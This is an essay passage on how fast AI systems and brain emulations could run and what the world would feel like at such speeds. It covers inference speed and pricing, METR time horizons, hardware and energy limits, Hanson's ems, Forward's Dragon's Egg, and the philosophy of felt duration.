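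Some of these changes would make the model worse. A model with fewer layers answers sooner but usually less well, so Branwen proposes running ten copies in parallel and picking the best answer. Goedecke's *Two different tricks for fast LLM inference* describes this tradeoff in early 2026, when OpenAI offered a version of its coding model called Spark. Spark wrote over 1,000 tokens a second, compared with 65 for the full model, but got confused in ways the full model didn't. Goedecke thought a sixfold speedup wouldn't be worth 20% more mistakes, because users spend more time dealing with mistakes than waiting.

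GPT-5.6 Sol on Ultrafast shows that a model can run faster without getting worse, if someone pays for the hardware. Customers can also pay for some extra speed on ordinary GPUs. A GPU can fetch a model's weights once and use them to process many customers' tokens together, which engineers call batching. Serving fewer customers at a time gives each a faster reply but divides the cost among fewer people. *Cerebras* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026) reports that Anthropic charged six times the normal price per token for a fast mode of its Opus 4.6 model, which was 2.5 times as fast at first and later less than twice as fast. At the initial speed, customers paid 15 times as much for each second of writing. Xie and his colleagues' firm still spent 80% of its AI budget on the fast mode in April 2026.

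### What a time horizon measures

The best-known measure of AI progress, the time horizon from the AI-testing nonprofit METR, is also in units of time. A model with a horizon of 27 hours, for example, would succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours. People often mistake the horizon for a speed, but it doesn't depend on how long the model itself takes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

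*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates a model's time horizon. METR pays professionals, mostly in software, to do tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the successful times. The model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve showing how its chance of success falls as the human time increases. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol writes 14 times as fast on Ultrafast as on the standard service, but its horizon should be the same, because the weights are the same and it should succeed at the same tasks.

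According to METR, when AI agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people. METR doesn't publish exact times because these depend heavily on which company is running the model and how the agent is set up. Agents are faster partly because they take fewer actions, since they can often write a program in one go and have less to look up. Their advantage is still smaller than their writing speed alone would suggest, as even a standard service produces words at 15 times the speed of speech. Much of what a model writes on a long task is probably intermediate reasoning, and the model also has to wait while its programs run.

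The horizon measures how long a chain of connected work a model can manage. METR wouldn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. Its typical long task is closer to debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that only makes sense to someone who remembers the earlier ones. A fast mind would have to be good at long, connected work, because it would go through so much of its own time between outside events. Suppose a model with a 27-hour horizon worked a million times as fast as a person. It would get through 27 hours of human work in a tenth of a second, and by then it would be as likely as not to have failed.

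Horizons are also hard to compare. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for an AI than two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The kind of task also matters. METR's November update included jobs that call for judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

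### Fitting a fast brain into a small enough space

A brain emulation would avoid these problems of comparison, because it would go through the same steps as a person. Suppose it computes the brain's state once per millisecond of simulated time, a reasonable interval for cells that fire at most a few hundred times a second. To run a million times faster than a person, it would have to complete each computation in one nanosecond. In that time, light travels 30 centimetres and a signal in a wire travels about 20.

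One of Erdil's readers argued that 2024 manufacturing methods could produce such a machine. The reader proposed giving every connection in the network its own multiplying circuit, so that no circuit has to wait. A language model with 175 billion connections would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100 chip, but could run one to two million times as fast as a brain.

Erdil replied that a machine of that kind would be too big. With 10^15 connections, roughly the number in a human brain by high estimates, the silicon would cover about two square kilometres. Light takes more than three microseconds to cross a kilometre, so the parts could synchronise only about 300,000 times a second, which is 300 times the brain's rate and far short of a million times.

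The reader answered that the parts don't all have to run in sync. Engineers could spread the circuits over thousands of chips, place the chips for each layer close together and join the groups with optical fibre. This is a good answer, because the parts of a brain don't run in sync either. Signals in its fastest fibres travel at 120 metres a second and take more than a millisecond to cross the roughly 15 centimetres from front to back. Signals in slower fibres, at about 13 metres a second, take more than 11 milliseconds. The emulation only has to deliver each signal as promptly as the brain would have.

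Signal speed limits how large the machine can be. Signals in wires travel about 1.7 million times as fast as those in the quickest nerve fibres. In an emulation running a million times faster than the brain, the connections replacing those fibres can therefore be 1.7 times as long as the originals, or about 25 centimetres from one end of the emulated brain to the other. Connections replacing slow fibres can be more than two metres long. The whole machine would have to fit into a space somewhere between the size of a suitcase and that of a small room.

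Two square kilometres of silicon would be too large for a million-fold speed-up, even folded up. In sheets a millimetre apart, with no space for cooling, it would fill a cube nearly 13 metres on each side, and a signal would take about 60 nanoseconds to cross it. That would limit the speed-up to between about 20,000 and 180,000 times, depending on which nerve fibres we need to match.

However, giving every connection its own circuit is wasteful. The circuit is needed only when a pulse arrives, and if that happens about once a second, it is idle for 999 of every 1,000 steps. Sharing circuits between connections would take far less silicon. The estimate of 10^15 operations a second for the whole brain already assumes something like this, so running a million times faster would take 10^21 operations a second.

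### Present chips and a million-speed brain

We can compare that figure with the Cerebras wafers that run GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Xie and his colleagues, each wafer can do about 1.56 × 10^16 operations a second, draws 25 kilowatts, and sits in a system whose parts cost about $450,000. For 10^21 operations a second, we would need:

10^21 ÷ (1.56 × 10^16) = about 64,000 wafers

These would draw 1.6 gigawatts, as much as a large power station produces, and the parts would cost about $29 billion. If each operation has to read one byte from memory, 48,000 wafers could supply the data, so memory speed within the wafers wouldn't be the tightest limit. Together, all the wafers would hold 2.8 petabytes, enough to store the strengths of 10^15 connections at one byte each.

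It's harder to get signals from one wafer to another in time. Each wafer can send out about 150 gigabytes a second, or 9.6 petabytes a second for all 64,000. If the brain has 10^11 cells that each send one pulse a second, and we count each pulse as one bit, a millionfold emulation would send 12.5 petabytes a second. That is only slightly more than the wafers can send, and many pulses would never have to leave their wafer. The bigger problem is the 2-microsecond delay between wafers, which would be two seconds for the emulated person. A brain in which one region received signals from another two seconds late would behave nothing like the original.

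A signal in a wire could travel 400 metres in 2 microseconds, and the wafers are much closer together than that, so the speed of light accounts for little of the delay. Most of it must come from the electronics that pass the data on, which engineers could in principle improve. With present systems, though, a company that bought all 64,000 wafers would have enough total computing power for the emulation but still couldn't run it at anything like a million times human speed.

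### Power and heat

The brain runs on 20 watts. A machine that used the same energy per step but took a million times as many steps per second would need 20 megawatts. An H100 does about 10^15 operations a second on 700 watts, so 10^21 operations a second would take 700 megawatts on chips of that kind, and the 1.6 gigawatts above on the wafers. OpenAI's agreement with Cerebras is for 750 megawatts of computing by 2028. A single company can evidently obtain power on this scale, though running one mind would take all of it.

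All of that power turns into heat. Cooling a Cerebras wafer means removing about 50 watts from every square centimetre, and the company had to design its own liquid cooling to do it. At the same rate, 20 megawatts would need about 40 square metres of cooled surface. Stacked in layers a centimetre apart, that surface would form a cube about 75 centimetres wide, small enough for all but the fastest fibres. The 64,000 wafers, packed as tightly, would form a cube about three metres wide. That is slightly too large even for the slow fibres, and its cooling system would have to remove heat on the scale of a power station's output.

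These figures reflect how inefficient today's chips are. No known law of physics requires a power station, because the physical minimum is much lower. To erase one bit of information at room temperature, a computer has to give off at least 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat, a limit that the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out in 1961. The brain uses about 2 × 10^-14 joules per operation, seven million times as much. At 10^21 operations a second, a millionfold emulation would need at least 3 watts if it erased one bit per operation, or 3 kilowatts if it erased a thousand.

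Reversible computing could in principle go below even this minimum. A reversible circuit doesn't erase its intermediate results. It can run its steps backwards and recover most of the energy it put in. But it wastes little energy only if it runs slowly, because the loss per operation is roughly proportional to how quickly the operation happens. If an operation takes time t, then its cost is roughly

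cost per operation = h × t + e ÷ t

where h is the rent of the hardware per second and e depends on the price of energy and on how much the circuit loses. A slow operation ties up the hardware for longer, and a quick one wastes more energy. The total is lowest when the two terms are equal. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, expects reversible hardware to let emulations use much less energy than human brains at the same speed, and predicts that they will spend about as much on renting hardware as on energy and cooling, which fits the formula.

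Slower minds could save energy by using more circuits and running each more slowly. A mind a million times faster than ours would benefit least from this, because the steps of a single brain have to follow one another, and at a nanosecond per step there is almost no room to slow the circuits down.

### What speed would cost

Hanson says that the cost of running an emulation is probably proportional to its speed, up to at least a million times human speed and down to at least a millionth of it. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, gives the reasoning. If Anna runs twice as fast as Ben, she needs about twice as much computing power, but no more memory, because the contents of her brain take up the same space at any speed. In symbols, with s for the speed-up factor:

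cost per second of clock time = memory + computing × s

cost per second of subjective time = memory ÷ s + computing

When computing costs more than memory, a year of thinking costs about the same at any speed. To run an emulation at a million times human speed, its owner would rent a million times as much computing, but for 32 seconds instead of a year. This would be slightly cheaper, because the memory would also be in use for only 32 seconds. When an emulation runs very slowly, memory becomes the main expense, and slowing the emulation further saves almost nothing. Hanson's middle estimate for the slowest speed worth using was a ten-billionth of human speed. Grace notes that someone who had lived at that pace since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year.

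The number of circuits needed grows in proportion to speed as long as each circuit can handle several connections in turn. A circuit that ticks once a nanosecond can handle a million connections in a one-millisecond step. If the brain runs a thousand times faster, the circuit has time for only a thousand connections per step, so the machine needs a thousand times as many circuits. At a million times faster, each circuit has time for only one connection per step. Beyond that, adding circuits doesn't help, and the circuits themselves must be faster.

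Prices now rise more steeply with speed than Hanson's rule predicts. Under the rule, a fast token would cost the same as a slow one, but Anthropic charged six times as much for fast tokens. Part of that difference wouldn't apply to emulations. Slow tokens are cheap because batching lets many customers share the same weights, and a single emulated person would have no one to share with. But the delays between chips would still apply. If adding GPUs eventually makes a language model slower, adding hardware to an emulation could easily do the same, long before it reached a millionfold speedup. Hanson's rule therefore assumes much better links between chips than we have now.

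Physics firmly limits how far a signal can travel in a nanosecond and how little energy a step can use, but a compact enough machine could run a million times faster than a brain within both limits. Engineers don't yet know how to build one, and someone would also need a reason to pay for it. The reader who defended the fast machine against Erdil doubted that anyone would pay, because the same silicon earns more when many slower systems share it. Hanson expects most emulations to run about a thousand times as fast as people. At that speed, a machine that used as much energy per step as the brain would draw 20 kilowatts. A 2-microsecond delay between wafers would amount to 2 milliseconds for the emulated person, which is within the range of delays in a real brain.

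## What would the world be like to such a mind?

Suppose an emulation a million times faster than a human runs on an office computer with a camera, a microphone, a loudspeaker and a network connection. A visitor walks in, says "Good morning, did you sleep well?" and stays for one minute. For the emulation, that minute lasts 1.9 subjective years.

### One minute in an office

Everything in the office would seem to the emulation to move at a millionth of its actual speed. Light would travel 300 metres per subjective second, a little slower than sound travels for us. The emulation would notice no delay in what it saw indoors, but a camera a kilometre away would show it everything more than three seconds late. Sound would travel a third of a millimetre per subjective second, so the visitor's voice would take almost two and a half subjective hours to cross three metres of office.

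At 160 words a minute, each spoken word lasts 4.3 subjective days, and the six-word greeting takes 26. A low voice vibrates about 120 times a second, or once every 2.3 subjective hours. Even the highest note people can hear would take 50 subjective seconds per vibration, so the office would be silent to the emulation. To follow the visitor, it would have to record the changes in air pressure and read the words off the recording. It could compose an answer in a subjective minute, but playing it through the loudspeaker would take subjective weeks.

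To a mind that thinks a million times faster than ours, one minute would last 1.9 subjective years. A person's blink would take about two days, and each step nearly six. Someone walking would move half a centimetre per subjective hour, about a tenth as fast as the tip of a wall clock's hour hand moves for us. Over the 1.9 years, the sun would move half its own width across the sky.

The office would also look dark if the camera took pictures as often as the emulation could look at them. Each picture would get a millionth of the usual light, so a well-lit office would look darker than a moonless night. Because so little moves, the emulation could instead see the office clearly as a series of photographs with longer exposures. An ordinary shutter time of 1/250 of a second is 67 subjective minutes, in which the visitor moves about half a centimetre.

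A message from the emulation to the far side of the Earth, 20,000 kilometres away, would take 18.5 subjective hours at the speed of light, or 28 hours through optical fibre. Even an immediate reply would take just as long to come back.

Bostrom's example of a falling teacup, which Milan reproduces, involves a mind only 10,000 times as fast as ours. A cup that falls 0.8 metres lands after 0.4 seconds, which would seem like about 70 minutes to such a mind, rather than the "several hours" that Bostrom gives. A three-hour fall would require a drop from nearly six metres. The friend who drops the cup would need about 50 of the 70 minutes to begin to react, which would leave less than 20 minutes to watch his body take the shape of "a frozen oops". Bostrom also allows time to read two scientific papers and take a nap, which would be hard to fit in. At a factor of a million there would be plenty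 of time, because the cup would seem to fall for nearly five days.

### A gigahertz computer at a kilohertz

In *Fast Minds and Slow Computers*, Jacob Cannell imagines a millionfold mind running on an artificial brain made of memristors, electronic parts that store information and compute with it in the same place, as the connections between neurons do. These parts would speed up the brain but not the ordinary computers around it. A gigahertz workstation would tick only a thousand times per subjective second, like a kilohertz machine. A program that takes 30 seconds to compile (translate into instructions the machine can run) would take nearly a subjective year. No graphics chip can draw 60 million frames a second, so Cannell puts the mind in a dark, empty room with a text terminal.

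Text would still arrive fast enough to read. A gigabit connection would deliver 1,000 bits, or about 20 words, per subjective second, five times as fast as people read. But a one-megabyte photograph would take more than two subjective hours to arrive.

Several readers doubted that the room had to be dark. They argued that anyone who could build such a brain could build graphics chips with the same technology, since drawing a picture splits easily into parts. The numbers support their argument. A games console does about 10^13 operations a second, so a simulated room of similar quality would need about 10^19 at a million times the speed, which is 1% of the 10^21 the brain itself would need.

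The chips would have to be as specialised as the brain, though. At 60 frames per subjective second, the mind needs a new picture every 17 nanoseconds. If drawing the room depended on even one of the small matrix multiplications that Erdil timed, the view would lag 4.5 subjective seconds behind every turn of the head. Cannell's dark room is a fair description of a fast brain with off-the-shelf computers, but someone who had paid for the brain could probably afford specialised chips too.

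Slow compilation is harder to get rid of. As one reader suggested, the mind could run thousands of workstations to work on separate parts of a large project at the same time. But each workstation would still tick a thousand times per subjective second, and a job whose steps had to run in order would take just as long.

### Small bodies

A human-sized robot body would be of little use to the emulation in the office, because reaching for a cup takes about half a second, which the emulation would experience as nearly six days. Hanson expects faster ems to use proportionally smaller bodies, so an em a thousand times as fast as a person would have a body about a millimetre tall.

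Small things vibrate faster than large ones. A short ruler sticking out over the edge of a table, for example, vibrates faster than a long one. An object a thousandth the length of another, with the same shape and material, vibrates a thousand times as fast. Small limbs therefore respond sooner, and the brain that controls them has to correct their movements more often. To an em that thinks a thousand times faster than we do, the limbs of a millimetre-tall body would seem to respond about as quickly as ours do to us.

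Gravity would seem weaker, because falling would seem to take longer. An em 1.7 millimetres tall would fall from its own height in 19 milliseconds, which would feel like 19 seconds to the em. A person falls from their own height in 0.6 seconds. Wind would seem stronger. The em would have a millionth of our surface area but only a billionth of our weight, so the same breeze would push it a thousand times as hard relative to its weight.

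*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) works through a milder case, a mind about 260 times as fast as a person's in a body 7 millimetres tall. With the very compact computers Drexler had proposed, the brain would fit inside the skull and use 16 watts. Hanson wrote that such people "would glow like Tinkerbell" in air, or might live underwater to keep cool. They would have to lose about 60 watts from every square centimetre of skin, and if they could lose it only by glowing, the skin would reach about 1,500 °C. They would also need higher-pitched sounds and might see less well by ordinary light. Hanson suggested that, to feel at home, they might live among tiny trees and houses under an artificial sun that rose about 260 times a day.

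Real animals don't follow this rule. Usain Bolt can run about six of his own heights per second. A thousandfold em that ran as well by its own clock would cover about 6,000 of its heights in one of our seconds, fast enough to keep up with him. No millimetre-tall animal runs nearly that fast. According to Physics Forums, Meyer-Vernet and Rospars found that top speed in body lengths per second is roughly the same from bacteria to whales.

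Smaller animals have quicker reflexes, but not in proportion to their size. According to Save the Elephants' *Not so fast*, the biologist Heather More and her colleagues found that reflexes take about 17 times as long in the largest land mammals as in the smallest, although an elephant is roughly a hundred times as long as a shrew. The evidence from animals therefore doesn't support Hanson's rule, but the rule could still hold for machines, because engineers wouldn't have to build an em's body from muscle and nerve.

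At a factor of a million, the rule gives a body 1.7 micrometres tall, about the size of a bacterium. The brain would not fit inside it and would have to control it from outside. Hanson (1994) also considered brains that stay in one place and operate distant bodies over fast connections.

### How far away a friend can be

Two people can talk naturally over a video link if the delay is shorter than their reaction times. Hanson applies the same test to ems who meet in virtual reality, and concludes that those a thousand times as fast as people must be within 15 kilometres of each other. That figure fits a delay of a tenth of a subjective second for a signal to go there and back:

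distance = speed of light × acceptable delay ÷ (2 × speed-up factor)

300,000 km/s × 0.1 s ÷ (2 × 1,000) = 15 km

Two minds running a million times faster than ours could talk naturally up to 15 metres apart, or 10 metres if the signal goes through fibre. They could hold a conversation within the same building but not across a street.

| | Factor of 1 | Factor of 1,000 | Factor of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
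| Height of a body in proportion | 1.7 m | 1.7 mm | 1.7 micrometres |
| Greatest distance for natural conversation | 15,000 km | 15 km | 15 m |
| Wait for an answer from the far side of the Earth | 0.13 seconds | 2.2 minutes | 37 hours |
| Wait for an answer from the Moon | 2.6 seconds | 43 minutes | 30 days |

The waits are in subjective time and assume that signals travel at the speed of light and that the other party answers instantly.

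In *Upload/Download*, a message to a mailing list, Keith Henson asks how much delay a society can tolerate before it breaks into smaller ones. He thinks the Roman Empire broke up partly because its communications failed, but he isn't sure that the example applies. A Roman courier needed weeks to reach a distant province, while millionfold minds on opposite sides of the Earth could exchange letters in a few days of their own time, even over today's networks. Delay alone would therefore probably give them less reason to drift apart than the Romans had. Travel would be far worse for them, since a half-hour drive across town would take 57 subjective years.

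### Thought speeds up and limbs don't

In *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how he introduces people to the risks of AI. He shows them a slow-motion video, filmed from a train pulling into a station, in which the people on the platform hardly move. He then asks them to imagine AI systems all over the world making decisions and acting ten million times faster than we do, while humans stand around like plants or rocks. Critch had tried the comparison on about 30 people, half of them with the video. All seemed more thoughtful afterwards, and those who watched the video spent longer coming up with their own ideas about what could go wrong.

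The video slows the scene down far less than the comparison it illustrates would. One reader worked out from the frame rates that the slowdown is about 26 times, so the train takes 4.6 seconds to stop in real time. Slowed down ten million times, the same arrival would last a year and a half.

The main objection is to the word "actions". Several readers pointed out that a faster processor doesn't make a motor or an arm any faster. One gave the example of a military drone, which would need at least 10,000 times the energy to fly 100 times as fast, because a moving object's energy rises with the square of its speed. Existing drones also couldn't stand the strain.

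A human-sized body could not keep up with a mind a million times faster than ours. A person reaching for a cup moves their hand at about one metre per second. For the gesture to take the same subjective time for the faster mind, the hand would have to move at a thousand kilometres per second. At that speed, a half-kilogram hand would carry as much energy as 60 tonnes of TNT.

Hanson's small bodies avoid this problem because a hand a thousandth of the size has only a thousandth as far to move. The hand of an em that thinks a thousand times faster than a person would move at the same speed as a person's, one metre per second. But a machine small enough to keep up with Critch's minds would be about the size of a virus, too small to pick up a cup.

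Critch's picture is right about how people would look to such a mind. The mind's own full-sized robots would look just as still.

One reader thought that a hundredfold advantage was much more plausible than a ten-millionfold one, and that most of the argument would still hold. At a hundredfold, a spoken word would seem to last about 40 seconds. People would look slow but not motionless, and the mind could think over every word while it listened.

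### Talking to the Slow Ones

In the novel *Dragon's Egg* (1980), the physicist Robert Forward imagined how two civilizations might communicate if one lived a million times faster than the other. The faster beings, the cheela, live on the surface of a neutron star. Each weighs about as much as a person but is the size of a sesame seed. Their bodies run on reactions between atomic nuclei, which are far faster than chemical reactions between atoms.

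Even in fiction, the speed ratio depends on what one compares. The star turns once every 0.2 seconds. In the novel's *Technical Appendix*, Forward notes that if one turn counts as a day, the cheela are only 430,000 times as fast as people. But they never sleep, and they count turns in groups of 144, with each group lasting 28.7 seconds. If a group counts as a year, the ratio is 1.1 million. Their life stages also fit a ratio of about a million, and the longest life lasts about 43 minutes, almost exactly the span von Baer gave his shortest-lived humans.

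Ordinary conversation with a human is hopeless at this ratio. Darling's encyclopedia entry on the novel *Dragon's Egg* quotes Forward's illustration from a 1987 article, in which a star creature hears "He..." on Sunday and "...lo" on the following Saturday.

The humans send their encyclopedia instead. Their laser carries 200 million bits a second, or 200 bits per cheela second, which is about five words. People read at roughly that speed, so a cheela could read the text as it arrived. But the whole encyclopedia takes half a day to send, or about 1,400 cheela years. It fills 25 memory crystals in alphabetical order, and each crystal takes half an hour to send, twice as long as a cheela's working life.

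In the other direction, a computer records what the cheela say and plays it back a million times more slowly. In the chapter *Interaction*, this works badly as conversation. One cheela breaks off mid-message to admire his own reflection, sure that the humans won't notice. Less than a minute later, his government has fallen, and the screen shows a crowd with knives surrounding him and a new official taking over. A tired crew member worries that if he sleeps for eight hours, he will miss a thousand years of history.

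By evening, the cheela have mostly worked things out for themselves before the human explanation arrives. Later they build a robot to talk to the humans in real time, so that no cheela has to spend a lifetime on a few sentences.

A brain emulation could take the easier option of slowing down to human speed, talking to the visitor for a minute, and then speeding up again. Forward's cheela can't do this, because their speed comes from the physics of their bodies.

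### Solitary confinement

Cannell's readers disagreed about whether a human mind could bear life at this speed. One argued that it would be like years of solitary confinement, which many people regard as torture. It might take ten days to turn a page and a month to hear a sentence. Exchanging messages with a million people at once would bring in words at the normal rate, but each person would still take weeks or months to reply. That estimate is about right, since a person who types 51 words a minute needs nine subjective months to write a 20-word message.

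Cannell answered that plenty of people like to be left alone with their work, and that the mind could change speed whenever it wanted. At human speed, it could live in a detailed virtual world and meet ordinary people. At a thousand times that speed, it would have cruder graphics and only other minds running at the same speed for company. At a million times, it would have a text terminal and any other minds that were as fast. The reader agreed that being able to change speed would be useful, but didn't think a person could spend most of a life that way, since even monks don't go for years without hearing anyone speak.

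The disagreement depends mostly on who controls the emulation's speed. Unlike a prisoner in solitary confinement, an emulation that can slow down can rejoin the world at any moment. It could also pause between events. In another discussion, a reader wrote that anyone bored with watching a bullet cross the room could just sleep for a few milliseconds. An emulation experiences no time while paused, so it would not have to endure the wait.

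The comparison with solitary confinement is much harder to dismiss if somebody else sets the mind's speed. If an operator left a lone emulation running at full speed and took a ten-minute break, the emulation would experience 19 years alone.

Company would help, and other emulations running at the same speed within 15 metres could provide it, although each would cost as much to run as the first. Forward's cheela aren't lonely, because their whole civilization is equally fast. Hanson thought that an upload with no connection to the world would probably go mad or attempt suicide, but that even crude eyes and fingers might make life worth living for someone who wrote novels or did mathematics. The emulation in the office could do either, though its readers would seem very slow to respond.

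All of this assumes a human mind. People get bored because of how human brains work, and a machine of another design might have nothing like boredom. A language model that has finished its reply computes nothing until the next message comes, so a long wait involves no more computation than a short one. It is also an open question whether even an emulated person would experience the world as slow.

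The emulation's human memory might fail before its patience did. The visitor's greeting would last 26 days for the emulation, which might forget how it began, though it could keep notes. Learning would be a more serious problem. Hanson expects emulations to become too inflexible to compete with younger ones after a few subjective centuries, as their minds settle into the habits of one environment. At a million times human speed, 300 years pass in less than two hours and 40 minutes, so a young emulation might become too inflexible to learn a new job within a single morning.

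## Would its time feel longer?

The emulation does 1.9 years of thinking in one minute of office time, but the minute might not feel like 1.9 years to it. That depends on what makes time feel long, which philosophers dispute even for ordinary people.

Judged duration is how much time a person believes has passed. Felt duration is how long an experience feels while it lasts. A dental patient can know from the clock that only six minutes have passed, even though those minutes feel much longer.

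Most research on time perception concerns judged duration. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen, in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, notes that psychologists have published almost nothing on felt duration as a separate matter, but there is some evidence that the two can differ. In experiments by Sylvie Droit-Volet, John Wearden and others, people's reports that time was passing quickly or slowly were unrelated to their estimates of how long a sound lasted, for sounds of up to half a minute, though the two were related at longer durations. Wearden and his colleagues also suspect that many reports of "fast time" are inferences rather than descriptions of a feeling. Somebody sees from a clock that it's later than expected and concludes that time flew. Bellingrath (2024), in *The emergence of subjective temporality*, drops the distinction and assumes that time feels slow whenever people estimate that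 more of it has passed.

White's *The curious case of the fast feelers* discusses a survey of 84 published cases of distorted time perception. In 33 of them, people saw events happen too fast. One, a stroke patient, saw the hospital's doctors move as if in a film running at the wrong speed. In another 16, events looked too slow. None of these patients mentioned the passage of time itself, and those who did say that time was rushing or crawling didn't describe anyone moving oddly. So the emulation could see the office in slow motion without feeling that time dragged.

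### What the emulation would believe

Psychologists often explain people's estimates of short intervals by an internal clock. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a version in which a pacemaker gives off pulses, a counter collects them, and the brain compares the total with totals it remembers. The evidence for such a clock is mainly that the model fits people's estimates, since nobody has firmly located one in the brain. People who don't know in advance that they will have to estimate an interval seem to work it out afterwards, for example from how much change they remember.

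Either method would mislead an emulation that didn't know its speed. Its pacemaker would run a million times faster than ours, so it would collect as many pulses in a microsecond as a person does in a second. After one second, it would remember 11.6 days of thoughts and would probably guess that about that much time had passed. If someone told it the speed-up factor, it could divide by a million and get the right answer, but this presumably wouldn't change how long the second had felt.

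### A world that speeds up with the mind

Suppose the emulation switches off its camera and lives in a simulated house sped up by the same factor. It boils an egg for four minutes by the kitchen timer. The emulation can't tell from anything in the house that only 0.24 milliseconds passed outside the simulation.

The philosopher Christopher Peacocke invented a similar case, Speeded-Up Earth, where everything happens twice as fast as here. Phillips (2013), in *Perceiving the Passing of Time*, thinks that a person there and their double on our Earth would feel durations in exactly the same way, because we experience only how long things last relative to one another. The philosopher David Chalmers has expressed sympathy with this view, but Peacocke used the case to argue the opposite.

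If Phillips is right, boiling the egg feels the same to the emulation as it would to a person. The emulation lives through 11.6 simulated days in one clock second, and each of them feels like a day. It doesn't experience one very long second, because it doesn't experience the clock second at all. If it experienced absolute durations instead, the egg might seem to boil in a fraction of a millisecond, and 11.6 days of thoughts might seem to take a second.

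The absolute view has the awkward consequence that the egg would feel a million times shorter in the fast run, yet the emulation could never notice, remember or report the difference. This is because the fast run goes through the same states as a run at human speed. An operator could even raise the speed gradually from 1 to a million times human speed over a simulated afternoon. On the absolute view, the felt length of everything would shrink to almost nothing, even if the emulation was saying that the afternoon was passing slowly. Phillips, crediting the philosopher Geoffrey Lee, acknowledges that gradual cases need more careful thought, but they seem to be a bigger problem for his opponents than for him.

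### Thoughts per event

Phillips developed his view to explain why people in mortal danger say that time slowed down. Suppose a climber falls for one second and says it seemed like ten. Her experience of the fall can't have lasted ten seconds, because the fall was over after one. Phillips suggests that she had far more thoughts during that second than usual, so the fall seemed to last as long as that much thinking normally takes. Valtteri Arstila, another philosopher, gave a similar explanation in 2012, but he thinks that people notice their own speed indirectly, from how often they can shift their attention or start a new action.

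In the 1970s, Russell Noyes and Roy Kletti interviewed accident survivors. Of those who had believed they were about to die, 78% said time had seemed to pass differently, nearly always more slowly, and 68% said their thoughts had sped up. One driver whose steering had failed at 60 miles an hour said the car seemed to take five minutes to stop, when it really took a few seconds.

Accident survivors often say both that the world slowed down and that their minds sped up, which is odd if they simply perceived one or the other. Phillips explains this by saying that people remember roughly how much they think in a second and how much happens around them in a second. These two measures normally agree, but in an accident they differ. A person who relies on the first concludes that the world has slowed, while a person who relies on the second concludes that their thoughts are racing.

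If the emulation in the office had been an ordinary person until an hour ago, it would remember how quickly people normally move and would say that the visitor had almost stopped. If it had always run at that speed, it would have learned that a spoken word takes four days, and nothing about the visitor would seem slow. Mogensen similarly argues that hummingbirds and fast emulations would each find the usual pace of their world neither fast nor slow.

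He suggests comparing such different minds by finding what makes time feel slow to a person on a particular occasion, then asking whether its normal level differs between minds. If Arstila and Phillips are right, we should compare how much thinking each mind does per outside event. The emulation does a million times as much thinking per event as a person when it is in the office, but the same amount when it is in the simulated house.

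This comparison requires a way to measure amounts of thinking, and Lee doubts that conscious processing has natural units. If one person spends a second remembering a face and another spends it adding 17 and 26, there is no obvious way to tell who did more thinking. The problem doesn't arise for two runs of the same emulation, but it gets worse as minds become less alike. Mogensen compares the problem to asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe. So the theory may give no answer for a machine whose thinking is nothing like ours.

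### Falling backwards off a tower

If time slowed down in an accident the way it does in a film, people should also be able to see things that are normally too quick for them. Stetson, Fiesta and Eagleman (2007) tested this in *Does Time Really Slow Down during a Frightening Event?* by dropping people from a tower.

Each participant wore a small display on the forearm that kept switching between a number and its negative image. Anyone can read the number at a low rate, but at a high enough rate the two images blend and the number disappears. The experimenters first found the fastest rate at which each person could read the number on the ground. A full cycle at that rate lasted 47 milliseconds on average for 13 people tested by day and 33 milliseconds for seven tested at night. They then made each person's cycle 6 milliseconds shorter and let the person fall 31 metres into a net, which took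 2.49 seconds.

Seven participants also used a stopwatch to estimate how long the fall lasted. Before jumping, they imagined a fall like the one they had just watched someone else take, and their estimates averaged 2.17 seconds. Afterwards, their estimates for their own falls averaged 2.96 seconds, 36% longer. If their vision had sped up by the same amount, they should have read about 79% of the digits correctly. They did much worse, and no better than people who took the test without falling.

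Stetson and colleagues concluded that time doesn't slow down during the fall. They suggest that a frightening event leaves a richer memory, which makes it seem longer afterwards. The experiment is good evidence that perception as a whole doesn't go into slow motion, but weaker evidence that the effect comes from memory. Phillips points out that the inference to memory assumes that felt duration depends on the time resolution of our eyesight. A person whose thoughts sped up while their eyesight stayed the same would also have failed to read the number.

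The stopwatch figures are only seven people's estimates of how long the falls lasted. The participants underestimated the other person's fall by 13% and overestimated their own by 19%, so a good part of the 36% difference comes from the low estimate for the other person's fall.

Buckley (2014), in *Slow time perception can be learned*, lists rival explanations for why time seems to slow down in danger: our senses might record more, our brains might sample more of what the senses record or process it faster, or our memories might store more. Arstila and Phillips reject the explanations based on sharper senses and richer memories. They favour faster processing, perhaps with more sampling.

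Survivors mostly reject the memory explanation too. The psychologist Steve Taylor polled 280 people about such experiences (results in Scientific American's *Why Time ‘Slows’ When You’re in Danger*). About 87% believed the slowing was real and happened at the time, and fewer than 3% thought it was an illusion. Their answers don't settle much, because an unusually rich memory would probably also seem like the memory of a long event.

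It isn't even clear that fear reliably makes time feel longer. *The mind's clock in sport* describes a study of novice skydivers in which the more frightened jumpers gave longer time estimates and the more excited ones gave shorter ones. But another paper is titled *Anxiety makes time pass quicker while fear has no effect*.

In people, vision, thought and estimates of time can evidently change separately. In an emulation they would all speed up together, because the same simulated brain produces them all. With a fast enough camera, the emulation could easily read the falling display, since each number would stay up for nearly six subjective hours.

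### Counting moments of experience

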